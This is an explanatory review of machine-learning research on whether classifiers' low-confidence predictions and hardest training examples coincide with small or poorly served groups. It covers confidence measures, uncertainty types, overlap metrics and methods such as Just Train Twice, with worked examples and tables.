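# Do a model's low-confidence predictions fall on underrepresented groups?

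## What is low confidence, and what makes a group underrepresented?

A machine-learning classifier can attach a confidence to each prediction, a number that expresses how certain the prediction is. A model that reads chest X-rays might output "pneumonia, 0.93" for one patient and "pneumonia, 0.55" for the next. The model computes this number without access to the right answer. A model with high overall accuracy can also do much worse on some groups of people than on others. The question is whether its low-confidence predictions fall on the groups where it does worse, particularly groups with few examples in the training data.

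The question matters most to an evaluator who has no demographic records. Evaluators usually find out whom a model fails by comparing error rates across groups, which requires group labels that are often unavailable. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts the collection of data on racial or ethnic origin, and US credit rules that require lenders to be fair without collecting an applicant's race, religion or sex. People also decline to answer. According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025), most institutions that run fairness audits lack complete demographic data, and in some settings data is missing more often for some groups than for others. An evaluator without group labels still has the model's predictions and confidences, and could sort the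 predictions by confidence and examine the lowest.

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) gives the classic account of representation bias, in which the mapping a model learns is more uncertain for new cases where training data are scarce. A small group in a region with little training data should therefore get less confident predictions. But "confident", "small group" and "fall on" each have more than one meaning, and two results can look contradictory because they use different ones.

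### Measures of confidence

The simplest measure of confidence is the highest class probability. If a two-class model gives 0.95 to one class and 0.05 to the other, its confidence is 0.95, and the lowest confidence it can have is 0.5. An evaluator picks a threshold, and the inputs with confidence below it form the low-confidence region.

Entropy uses all of the probabilities. Writing p_j for the probability of class j, it is

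H = −Σ_j p_j log₂ p_j

in bits. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, use it to study what happens in law when a system withholds or flags its uncertain predictions. For two classes the entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 bit when both classes have probability 0.5. At 0.95 it is about 0.29 bits. High entropy means low confidence.

A third measure is the gap in probability between the two most probable classes. The gap shrinks to zero at the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the prediction switches from one class to another, so a small gap is one way to define "near the boundary".

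With two classes, these three measures rank cases in the same order, but with more classes they can disagree. Suppose one image has class probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27. The first prediction is less confident when measured by the gap between the top two probabilities (0.01 against 0.17), but the second is less confident when measured by highest probability or entropy. An evaluator who reviews "the least confident 10%" will therefore review somewhat different people depending on the measure.

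The fourth measure needs more than one prediction per case. Researchers train several models (an ensemble), or run one network repeatedly while switching off a random part of it on each pass (dropout), and measure how much the outputs disagree. A common formula takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two models both give a case a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5, every entropy is 1 bit, and the disagreement is 0. If one gives 0.95 and the other 0.05, the average is still 0.5 and its entropy is still 1 bit, but the individual entropies are only about 0.29 bits each, so the disagreement is about 0.71 bits.

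Similar measures exist for language models. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compares the probability a model assigns to its answer, the confidence it expresses in words when prompted, and the agreement among several sampled answers.

### Why a model is uncertain

The two-model example shows why disagreement between models is useful. When every model gives 0.5, the two outcomes may be equally likely. When the models contradict each other, the training data have probably not settled the matter. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the cases themselves, which more data of the same kind cannot reduce. If small groups have too little data, this should appear as epistemic uncertainty. A single probability of 0.5 does not reveal which kind is present. As *Quantifying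 Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) points out, a uniform prediction looks the same whether the learner knows nothing or knows that the outcomes are equally likely.

To reduce uncertainty, additional data must also come from the right place. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a toy world of two regions. All the training data come from region A, where the labels are fair coin flips. In region B, every label equals one hidden bit. A million more samples from A carry no information about B, while a single sample from B reveals the bit. Young also treats the case in which a small fraction η of the samples comes from B. The uncertainty about B then barely falls until the sample size is on the order of 1/η. By the same reasoning, a larger data set that still leaves out a rare group does not reduce uncertainty about that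 group.

Disagreement between models is an imperfect measure of uncertainty. Young shows that it depends on the training procedure. Under one kind of training, the models converge on the same output while real uncertainty remains, and under another, their disagreement is noise left over from the random starting weights. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested 17 estimation methods, including ensembles and dropout, on 13 data sets with real inputs and artificial targets, so the true uncertainty was known. The rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 for the worst method to 0.69 for the best. The tasks involved predicting quantities rather than classes, so the figures may not apply directly to classification. Wizgall and colleagues also note that the field has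 no universally accepted definition of the two kinds of uncertainty, so any "epistemic" score is best treated as the output of a particular method.

### Confidence is not hardness

A hard example is an input that the model gets wrong, learns late in training, or fits with high loss, which is the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. Judging any of these requires knowing the right answer.

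A model might label a photograph of a duck standing in a field "landbird" with probability 0.98. Its confidence is near the maximum, but so is the example's hardness, because the correct label got a probability of only 0.02. Evaluators want to find such confident errors, but sorting predictions from least to most confident puts them near the end of the list.

Published work easily shifts from measuring confidence to measuring hardness. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2021) adopts the highest class probability as its measure of uncertainty but, because it studies training, scores each example by the probability of its true label, which measures hardness instead. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), a well-known method, explicitly selects examples by hardness. It trains a second model with extra weight on the training examples that a first model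 misclassified, so it needs the correct label for every training example.

A list of hard examples also mixes rare cases with mislabeled ones unless a further step distinguishes them. D'souza and colleagues built training sets of small images in which 20% of the examples were rare and another 20% had shuffled labels. By the end of ordinary training, both kinds had probabilities in the same low range, so no ranking could separate them. Adding randomly flipped and cropped versions of the images during training made the two kinds distinguishable.

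When a model is deployed, the right answers may not exist yet. Sargeant and colleagues consider loan default and reoffending, where the model predicts an event that has not happened. An evaluator can compute the model's confidence immediately but has to wait years for the outcomes needed to compute hardness, and may never get them.

### Small, badly served, disadvantaged

"Underrepresented" has at least three senses in this literature, which need separate names. An underrepresented group has few examples in the training data. The worst group is the one on which the model is least accurate when it answers every case. A disadvantaged group is one that society treats worse, regardless of its size. *Mining the Minoria* (2024) looks for groups that are unknown, underrepresented and underperforming, so it appears to treat these as distinct properties.

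Having few examples lowers a model's accuracy on some groups but hardly affects it on others. In *FairLLaVA* (2026), vision-language models tested on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR almost always performed best for Black patients, who had fewer than half as many samples as White patients. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied a group's share of the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100%. Their X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. Their skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the fine-tuning data left that source out.

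*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) tested the link between small numbers and unfairness by deleting every member of the disadvantaged group from the training data while keeping them in the test data. It then measured the gap between groups in the share of positive cases the model caught. In six of eight comparisons, the gap did not widen significantly. Wrong labels widened it more. On a set of chest X-rays, removing all the women raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.06. Leaving the women in and relabelling a fifth of their positive cases as negative raised it to 0.09, and relabelling all of those cases raised it to 0.48.

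Social disadvantage and small numbers can each occur without the other. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) observes that a group may be a national minority but a regional majority, or large but still shut out of institutions. *Uncertainty-based Fairness Measures* (2023) reports that in COMPAS, a data set of US criminal defendants, Black defendants have more samples than other groups, but predictions about them have higher epistemic uncertainty.

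Many of the experiments use groups that arise from a spurious correlation rather than communities of people. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in most of the training data but is not part of the task. The standard example is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by placing photographs of birds on land and water backgrounds. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. More than 98% of the training images with a land background show a landbird, so a model can do very well in training by relying on the background. CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, does contain people, but its small group is blond men, who appear in 1,387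 of the 162,770 training images. Men make up about 42% of the training set, and the group is small because blond hair is correlated with being female in the data.

The label is half of the definition of groups of this kind. Nobody can place a new photograph among the "waterbirds on land" without knowing that the bird is a waterbird, whereas a patient's age or ethnicity is defined independently of the diagnosis. Evidence from Waterbirds is relevant to what happens when a shortcut fails, but finding out whether it carries over to demographic groups requires evidence about those groups.

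### Three questions about overlap

Suppose a model classifies 10,000 cases, 500 of which belong to some group, and an evaluator flags the 1,000 with the least confident predictions. Of the flagged cases, 100 belong to the group.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the group | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Not in the group | 900 | 8,600 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The group receives low-confidence predictions at about twice the rate of everyone else. Recall, the share of the group that is flagged as low-confidence, is 100/500, or 20%. For everyone else, the share is 900/9,500, or about 9.5%.

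Precision, the share of flagged cases that belong to the group, shows whether the low-confidence predictions come mostly from it. Here precision is 100/1,000, or 10%, so they do not. The group's size also limits precision. Even if all 500 members had been among the 1,000 flagged cases, precision would have been only 50%, and for a group of 50 it could not have exceeded 5%.

Enrichment corrects for a group's size by dividing precision, the group's share of the flagged cases, by its share of all cases. A group that makes up 5% of all cases and 10% of flagged cases has an enrichment of 2. An enrichment of 1 means no overlap beyond chance. Both shares have to come from the same data. For example, waterbirds on land are about 1% of the training images and 11% of the test images, so a precision of 11% on the test set is an enrichment of 1. Dividing by the training share would wrongly give about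 10.

The third question is whether low confidence identifies the group's errors, which the table does not show. Suppose the model is wrong about 80 of the 500 members. If 70 of those errors are among the 100 flagged members, the review catches nearly 88% of them. If only 5 are, the review misses the other 75, which are among the 400 members the model classified confidently. Recall is 20%, precision 10% and enrichment 2 in both cases. This question matters most to an evaluator who wants to know whom the model fails, and it is the only one of the three that requires right answers as well as group labels.

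### Calibration and ranking

Calibration and ranking quality both matter for using a confidence score to find errors. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 0.8 confidence are right. Ranking quality is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is usually called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), and a value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

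A model can be well calibrated without ranking its answers well, and it can rank them well without being calibrated. Grimbly gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every item. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for ranking because every answer ties. Now suppose a model is right half the time and gives 0.99 to each right answer and 0.95 to each wrong one. It is badly overconfident, yet a threshold at 0.97 would catch every error. Sorting a file uses only the order, so the evaluator needs good ranking. Grimbly notes that recalibration that preserves the order does not change AUROC. Calibration matters when someone fixes a threshold in advance and attaches a meaning to it, as in selective classification, where a model abstains below the threshold.

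Both properties can also hold for a population and fail within a group, and Sargeant and colleagues build this possibility into their assumptions. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 0.8 confidence and 800 are right, so it is calibrated at that level. If 50 of those answers concern members of a small group and only 25 of them are right, the model's accuracy for that group is 50%. The other 950 answers are still right nearly 82% of the time, so the overall figure doesn't show the group's lower accuracy.

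## Why might low confidence and small groups coincide, and why might they not?

The expectation that small groups get low-confidence predictions starts from the arithmetic of sampling. Suppose a model has to estimate what share of a group repays its loans. The standard error, a measure of how far the estimate typically lands from the truth, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true rate and n is the number of training examples. With p = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.071 for a group with 50 examples and 0.007 for a group with 5,000. If many models each train on a fresh sample from the same population, their estimates for the small group will scatter ten times as widely. At a true rate of 0.55, roughly a fifth of the models would put the small group's rate below 0.5 and predict default, and almost none would do so for the large group.

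If this argument is right, models will disagree with each other, but a single model's confidence need not be low. When the true rate is 0.5, an error in either direction raises a model's highest class probability above 0.5. A model that output its estimates unchanged would have an average confidence of about 0.56 for the small group and 0.51 for the large one. An evaluator with a single model could therefore find slightly higher confidence for the small group purely because of noise.

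### How much of a group's error is sampling noise?

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a group's expected error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available variables. Bias is the gap between that predictor and the majority vote of models trained on many different samples. Variance reflects how often individual models disagree with that vote. Sampling error is part of variance, which more examples from the group should reduce.

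Their experiment used the Adult data set, which contains census records labelled by whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model missed a different share of high earners among women than among men, and this gap shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. Extrapolating to unlimited data still left a gap of about 0.04, and a gap of 0.08 in the false positive rate, so sampling error explained a large part of the disparity but not all of it.

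A group's size is also a poor guide to how much data informs a model's predictions for it, because the model learns from every group. When Chen and colleagues fitted a separate classifier to each of two groups, error rates rose for both. They also predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. Hispanic patients had the lowest error of five ethnic groups, though they made up only 3.4% of the sample, compared with 70.8% for White patients. The "Other" category, at 14.8% of the sample, had the highest error.

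Ensembles, the usual tool for detecting high variance, can miss part of it. The sampling argument is about models trained on different data, but the models in a standard ensemble train on the same data and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, measured how much variance this misses. They divided 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each to predict trip duration. The variance across all 500 networks averaged about 0.013, while the ensemble estimate was about 0.008. Most of the difference came from variation between subsets, which is the part the sampling argument depends on.

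Ensemble disagreement can also be higher on the group the model serves better. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, trained ensembles of ten networks on face photographs and chest X-rays. The level of disagreement differed clearly between groups on some tasks and was almost the same on others. They then built an artificial dataset from pictures of shirts and T-shirts. Each input for one group contained the same picture twice, while each input for the other contained two different pictures of the same kind of garment. The networks disagreed more about the second group because each could rely on either picture or both. Averaging their predictions improved performance for that group but barely changed it for the other. Because the extra disagreement came from having more information to choose from, an evaluator who used it to find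 the worse-served group would have picked the wrong one.

### Distance to the decision boundary

Small groups might also lie closer to the decision boundary. Das, Romanelli and Fioretto (2024) found this pattern in *Disparate Impact on Group Accuracy of Linearization for Private Inference*, which studies linearisation, a way to reduce the computation needed to run networks on encrypted data. Linearisation replaces many of a network's nonlinear units with linear ones, which limits how closely the boundary can bend around the data. They trained networks on UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 face photographs in which 42.5% of the faces are labelled "white" and 7.1% fall into the smallest category, "other". In a network that kept only 2% of its nonlinear units, the smaller groups tended to be closer to the boundary and to have lower accuracy than the larger groups.

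The explanation involves the curvature of the loss, or how steeply a group's loss rises as the model's parameters move away from their trained values. If linearisation moves the parameters by a distance D, then the increase in a group's loss is at most about

gD + ½λD²

where g is the length of the group's average gradient and λ is its greatest curvature. The same change to the model can therefore do more damage to a group with high curvature. For a two-class model, Das and colleagues then derive an upper limit on λ from two terms. One contains h(1 − h), where h is the predicted probability. This product is 0.25 at the boundary, where h = 0.5, and only 0.0475 at h = 0.95, so a group with many near-boundary cases has a higher limit. Measured curvature on UTKFace was indeed consistently higher for the smaller groups.

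But the second term grows with the size of the prediction error. A group on which the model is confident but wrong can also have a high limit, so high curvature does not establish low confidence. The UTKFace result is further restricted because the networks were predicting the race label itself, so the small group was also a rare class. A class's rarity can lower the probability a model assigns to it, but this effect does not apply to, say, the diagnosis of a patient from a small ethnic group.

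In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) come closer to the demographic question, because their UTKFace models predicted age and they compared distances to the decision boundary by race and gender. For logistic regression, they calculated the distance exactly. The median was 0.12 on UTKFace and 0.38 on Adience, another set of faces. For deep networks, they estimated the distance in two ways. They searched for a small change to the image that flips the prediction, which gives an upper bound. They also used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the image many times and calculates a radius within which a smoothed version of the model keeps its prediction. This radius gives a lower bound.

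By the smoothing estimate, faces labelled "black" were less robust than the rest in every model and faces labelled "asian" were more robust, even though Das and colleagues report that black faces are the second-largest group in UTKFace, at 19.1%, and Asian faces make up only 14.5%. In the logistic regression, gender made little difference on Adience and no notable difference on UTKFace. Some of the race differences were already present after one pass through the data in networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, but not in a network trained from scratch. A group's distance from the boundary can therefore reflect the pretraining data, in which its share may have been quite different.

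The estimates are rough. Across 151 groups and classes in five data sets, the image-changing methods agreed with the exact logistic-regression calculation on whether a group was nearer to the boundary or farther from it than the rest in 125 cases, and smoothing agreed in 101. The score also counts every misclassified image against its group, however far the image is from the boundary, so a group with many confident errors would appear to be near the boundary.

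Two predictions with the same confidence can also be at different distances from the decision boundary. Nanda and colleagues approximate this distance by dividing the model's score by the score's slope, which is how fast the score changes as the image changes. In a two-class model, two images with a score of 2 both have a probability of 0.88, but if their slopes are 4 and 20, their distances are 0.5 and 0.1.

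### When the majority's rule is wrong for the minority

Suppose a lender's records contain 5,000 people from a large group and 50 from a small one, all with the same job history. In the large group, 95% of people repaid their loans, compared with 10% in the small group. A model that cannot tell the groups apart, or does not use the difference, estimates the repayment rate at 4,755/5,050, or about 0.94. It predicts repayment for everyone with 94% confidence and is wrong for 90% of the small group.

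These predictions don't look uncertain. The estimate of 0.94 has a standard error of about 0.003, so models trained on fresh samples would give nearly the same answer. Ten times as much data with the same mix of people would leave the estimate unchanged. In the terms of Chen and colleagues, the small group's problem is bias, and variance would help, because in a two-class problem where the models' majority vote is wrong, any model that disagrees with it is right.

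The sampling argument therefore holds only if the model estimates the small group's rate separately. If the records include a variable that distinguishes the groups, and the model uses it, the estimate for the small group becomes about 0.10 with a standard error of 0.04, which is noisier than before but far more accurate.

Ordinary training does little to make a model learn the distinction, because it minimises the average loss and a small group contributes little to that average. Das and colleagues show this for two groups, whose gradients, weighted by group size, cancel out at the end of training. Unless both gradients are zero, the average gradient for a group of 50 must then be 100 times as large as that for a group of 5,000. The model's parameters end up close to the best ones for the large group, and a change that would quickly reduce the small group's loss would raise the total loss.

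More elaborate uncertainty estimates have the same weakness. Jiménez and colleagues argue that the leading methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are incomplete because they measure variance and leave out bias. They tested eight methods on artificial data with one input and a known true curve. With 100 training points, an ensemble's predictions deviated from the curve by 0.147 on average, but its epistemic estimate was a variance of 0.007, or a standard deviation of about 0.08. With 500 points, the deviation was 0.100 and the standard deviation about 0.06. Most of the other methods also had a bias larger than their estimate, although two Bayesian methods gave estimates far above their bias.

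They conclude that bias is often larger than the epistemic estimate and largely uncorrelated with it. The figures they cite are averages for each method, which are weak evidence about whether the two vary together across inputs. Their plots are stronger evidence, showing that as the training set grew from 50 points to 500, the epistemic estimate shrank even in the region where the model remained systematically wrong.

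In these experiments, some of the bias appeared as aleatoric uncertainty, which is meant to measure only the noise in the outcome. The models learned this noise as a variance, and under the usual training method the learned variance equals the true variance plus the square of the prediction's error. If the true variance is 0.01 and the prediction is off by 0.5, the learned variance is 0.26. An evaluator would take all of this for noise and wrongly conclude that better modelling could not help. The experiments involve predicting quantities and contain no demographic groups, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how often it affects minorities.

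### Unequal service without unequal numbers

A model can also perform poorly on a group even when every group has the same number of examples. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2022) attributes part of this to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before complex ones. If one group's patterns are simpler, training on both groups together may favour that group and worsen performance on the other.

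The amplification factor measures this effect. It is the accuracy gap between two groups when one model is trained on both, divided by the gap when a separate model is trained on each. In tasks built from pairs of image classes, with equal numbers in each group, the factor was 1.19 for ResNet-18, a widely used image network, and 0.84 for LeNet, an older and simpler one. So whether training on both groups widens or narrows the gap can depend on the model, though the simpler models also had poor accuracy overall.

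Bell and Sagun found the same thing with photographs of faces. They took the FairFace dataset, equalised the number of images per race label and matched the distribution of ages. A ResNet-18 trained to predict age was least accurate on faces labelled as black, and all but one of the gaps between that group and the others were wider than expected from training a model on each group separately. The gaps narrowed when they added images of black faces until that group was about 1.6 times the size of each of the others. A group can therefore need more data without being underrepresented. They measured accuracy, not confidence, so their results don't show whether low confidence would have singled out the group with the lowest accuracy.

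### Large groups can be uncertain too

A model may have low confidence because the cases are hard to predict, which can happen in a group of any size. In the Adult data, Chen and colleagues estimated the noise at between 0.10 and 0.19 for men, the larger group, and between 0.04 and 0.07 for women.

Base rates help explain the difference. Outside executive and managerial jobs, 26% of the men and 9% of the women earned more than $50,000. With no other information, the entropy of a prediction would be about 0.83 bits for a man and 0.44 bits for a woman. More records of the same kind would not reduce this uncertainty, although new variables might.

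The model was more accurate for women, the smaller group, than for men. It was well calibrated for both, so its predictions about men must have been less confident on average. A reviewer who started with the least confident predictions would tend to see more men. Yet among executives and managers, the model made more serious errors about women, missing 41% of the high earners, compared with 16% for men.

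The table sets out what each cause does to a group's predictions.

| Cause | Does confidence fall? | Does accuracy fall? | Would more data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples, with the group's pattern estimated separately | Models trained on different samples disagree more, but one model's probability need not fall | Usually | Yes, if the data come from that group |
| Cases close to the decision boundary | Often, but distance also depends on the slope of the score | Often, especially after small changes to the input or model | Only if the boundary is in the wrong place |
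| The majority's rule applied to a minority it does not fit | Not necessarily; it can stay high | Yes | Not with the same mix and variables; the data must distinguish the group and include enough of it |
| Simplicity bias against a group with more complex patterns | Unknown; the experiments measured accuracy | Yes, in some models | Yes, extra examples of the harder group narrowed the gap |
| Ambiguous cases or a base rate near one half | Yes, in a calibrated model | Yes | No, but new variables might |

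## Do the hardest training examples come from minority groups?

The most detailed measurements of how much difficult cases overlap with small groups are of hard training examples. Many of them derive from Just Train Twice, a method by Liu and colleagues that upweights the training examples a first model misclassifies. The method does not use group labels for its training examples, but Liu and colleagues had these labels and used them afterwards to check which groups the misclassified examples came from.

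### Training twice

The first model trains in the ordinary way, but only for a limited number of passes through the data. The training examples it still gets wrong form the error set. A second model then trains on the same data, but with each example in the error set included several times. The user has to choose the number of passes and the number of repeats.

The method relies on the order in which networks learn. Early in training, a network tends to pick up an easy shortcut, such as "land background means landbird", and misclassifies the exceptions. With more training, it memorises the exceptions too, and the error set shrinks. On Waterbirds, the second model did best on the worst group when the first had trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and did worse when the first had stopped much earlier or later.

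Memorisation can even leave a model with no training errors to examine. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained classifiers on nine image sets with strong shortcuts, eight of which had only eight training images in each minority group. Seven of the nine models classified every training image correctly, yet on new images their accuracy for the worst group was between 1% and 42%.

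### How much of the worst group is hard?

Liu and colleagues tested their method on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text data sets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is that contradictions often contain negation words. In CivilComments, the model decides whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is that toxic comments mention certain demographic identities more often. For each data set, Liu and colleagues counted how many examples in the error set came from the group on which an ordinary model was least accurate.

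| Data set | Worst group's share of training data | Recall | Precision | Error set's approximate share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% | 5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | 9% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% | 30% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | 11% |

The last column follows from the others: multiply the group's share by its recall and divide by the precision.

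On Waterbirds, the worst group is the 56 waterbirds on land. The hard examples (the error set) include 49 of them, but roughly four in five of the set's approximately 257 images belong to other groups. The pattern is the same on CelebA and CivilComments. MultiNLI is much weaker evidence because its error set is about 30% of the training data. A random selection of that size would contain about 30% of the worst group, so the error set's recall of 67.1% is only a little over twice what chance would give.

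The choice of group also favours a high figure. Liu and colleagues picked the group on which an ordinary model makes the most errors, then looked for it among the errors of a similar model trained more briefly, so some enrichment was nearly guaranteed. The results show that a model's training errors can reveal where it will fail on new data, but they provide less evidence about small groups on which a model performs well.

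### Rare labels as well as rare groups

Liu and colleagues report each group's enrichment in the Waterbirds error set, which lets us estimate how many of the set's images come from each group.

| Group | Training images | Enrichment | Images in the error set | Ordinary model's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 15.92 | 49 | 72.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.97 | about 69 | 73.3% |
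| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | about 136 | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | about 4 | 99.3% |

More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, for which the shortcut gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that these images are hard because their label is rare, since only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. The label's rarity may also explain why the error set contains 87.5% of the waterbirds on land but only about 37% of the landbirds on water, even though the ordinary model is about equally accurate on these two minority groups.

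In CelebA, only 15% of the training images are labeled "blond". Blond women make up about 14% of the data but roughly three quarters of the error set, an enrichment of 5.42, even though the ordinary model classifies about 89% of them correctly. A reviewer searching the error set for a minority group that the model classifies poorly would mostly see blond women, and fewer than one image in ten would show a blond man.

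Liu and colleagues ran two further tests on Waterbirds to see which parts of the error set matter. When they removed the waterbirds on water, the second model's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so upweighting the rare label also helped. When they instead replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only to 86.0%. The method therefore seems to work by changing the mix of groups in the training data, and it hardly matters which members of a group the first model got wrong. Hardness was useful here mainly as a rough guide to group membership.

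### Upweighting the highest losses

CVaR (conditional value at risk) training minimises the average loss over the fraction α of the training data with the highest loss, and it reselects those examples at every step instead of collecting errors once. In principle, this protects small groups without identifying them. If α is no larger than a group's share of the data, the average loss over the selected examples is at least as high as the group's average loss, so reducing the first lowers the upper bound on the second.

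Most of the selected examples can come from outside the minority group. On CelebA, the best value of α was 0.00852, which selects 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, exactly the number that show blond men. The selection included 13% of the blond men. Because the selection and the group are the same size, blond men also made up about 13% of the selection, slightly more than their 9.4% share of the error set of Just Train Twice. They were still about 15 times as common among the highest-loss images as in the training data as a whole.

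On Waterbirds, the best α was 0.2, which selects the fifth of the images with the highest loss. During training, that fifth oscillated between containing most of the waterbirds on land and containing as few as 20% of them, which is what a random fifth would contain.

A likely reason is that giving a group extra weight lowers its loss, and other examples then replace it among those with the highest loss. Liu and colleagues found that their own method has the same problem. When they recomputed the error set every 10 passes during the second model's training, accuracy on the worst group was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50 passes. Which examples count as hard thus depends on when in training the errors are measured. With its usual fixed error set, Just Train Twice reached worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, while CVaR training reached 75.9%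 and 64.4%.

### Newer ways to find minority examples

Later methods have improved precision by making the first model more dependent on the shortcut. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) starts from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. It uses the class names to identify the part of CLIP's image features that describes the bird, removes that part, and trains a classifier on what remains. With less information about the bird, the classifier relies more on the background, so a larger share of its errors fall on images in which the background is misleading.

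On Waterbirds, this classifier misclassified about 102 images, including 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land, the worst group. That is a recall of 80.4% and a precision of 44.3%. With the same CLIP features, Just Train Twice had a recall of 78.6% and a precision of 24.1%. When Zhu and colleagues trained a final model on the inferred groups, its accuracy on the worst group was 84.3%, not far below the 86.8% they obtained with the true group labels.

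In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) looks for minority examples after training, when the model makes almost no errors on the training set. Kumar expects a prediction based on a shared rule, such as one that uses the background, to stay the same after a small change to the image, and a memorised exception to change. The method blurs each training image and flags it if the predicted class changes. Blurring changed the prediction for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water.

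Kumar's blur test had a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6% for the two minority groups combined. The figures above are not comparable because they count only waterbirds on land. For that group alone, Kumar's precision would be about 8%, since 39 of the 462 flagged images belong to it. The error set of Just Train Twice has a recall of about 49% and a precision of about 46% for both minority groups, so the blur test finds more of the minority images but also raises more false alarms. Rebalancing the training data with the flagged images raised accuracy on the worst group from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using the true group labels. Kumar used one data set and one random seed, and did not test other amounts of blur.

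The blur test is unusual because it can flag an image without its correct label. However, Kumar applied it only to images the model had trained on, and it may not work for auditing a deployed model. The explanation for why the test works depends on memorisation, and a model has not memorised a new photograph of a waterbird on land. It may classify the photograph by its background and give the same wrong answer after blurring, in which case the test would miss the error.

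### Choosing the settings requires group labels

Just Train Twice needs no group labels for its training examples, but Liu and colleagues used group labels in a separate validation set to choose its settings. They trained versions with different numbers of passes and repeats, among other settings, and kept the one with the highest accuracy on its worst group. When they chose by average accuracy instead, accuracy on the worst group fell sharply.

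| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| CVaR training | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |

All figures are test accuracies on the worst group. Learning from Failure is an older method that also trains a deliberately biased model to find minority examples. An ordinary model tuned on the worst group, using group labels, reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. All three methods did worse than this when tuned without group labels.

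Average accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a stopping time that makes the error set informative, because small groups barely affect it. In data with the same mix as the Waterbirds training set, a model that got every waterbird on land wrong would lose only 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy. Tuning on the average tended to favour longer training and weaker regularisation (a penalty that keeps the model's parameters small), both of which help a model memorise the exceptions, which removes them from the error set.

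A small number of labels can be enough. On Waterbirds, accuracy reached 86.9% with a validation set of 119 images, but fell to 76.0% with half as many. Delzer and Bender had only two validation images per minority group in most of their data sets. With two images, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and they conclude that it is not a reliable basis for choosing a model. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), which studies learning for many groups at once, similarly reports that with 260 training examples, tuning one method for the worst group could leave that group with a higher loss than tuning for everyone.

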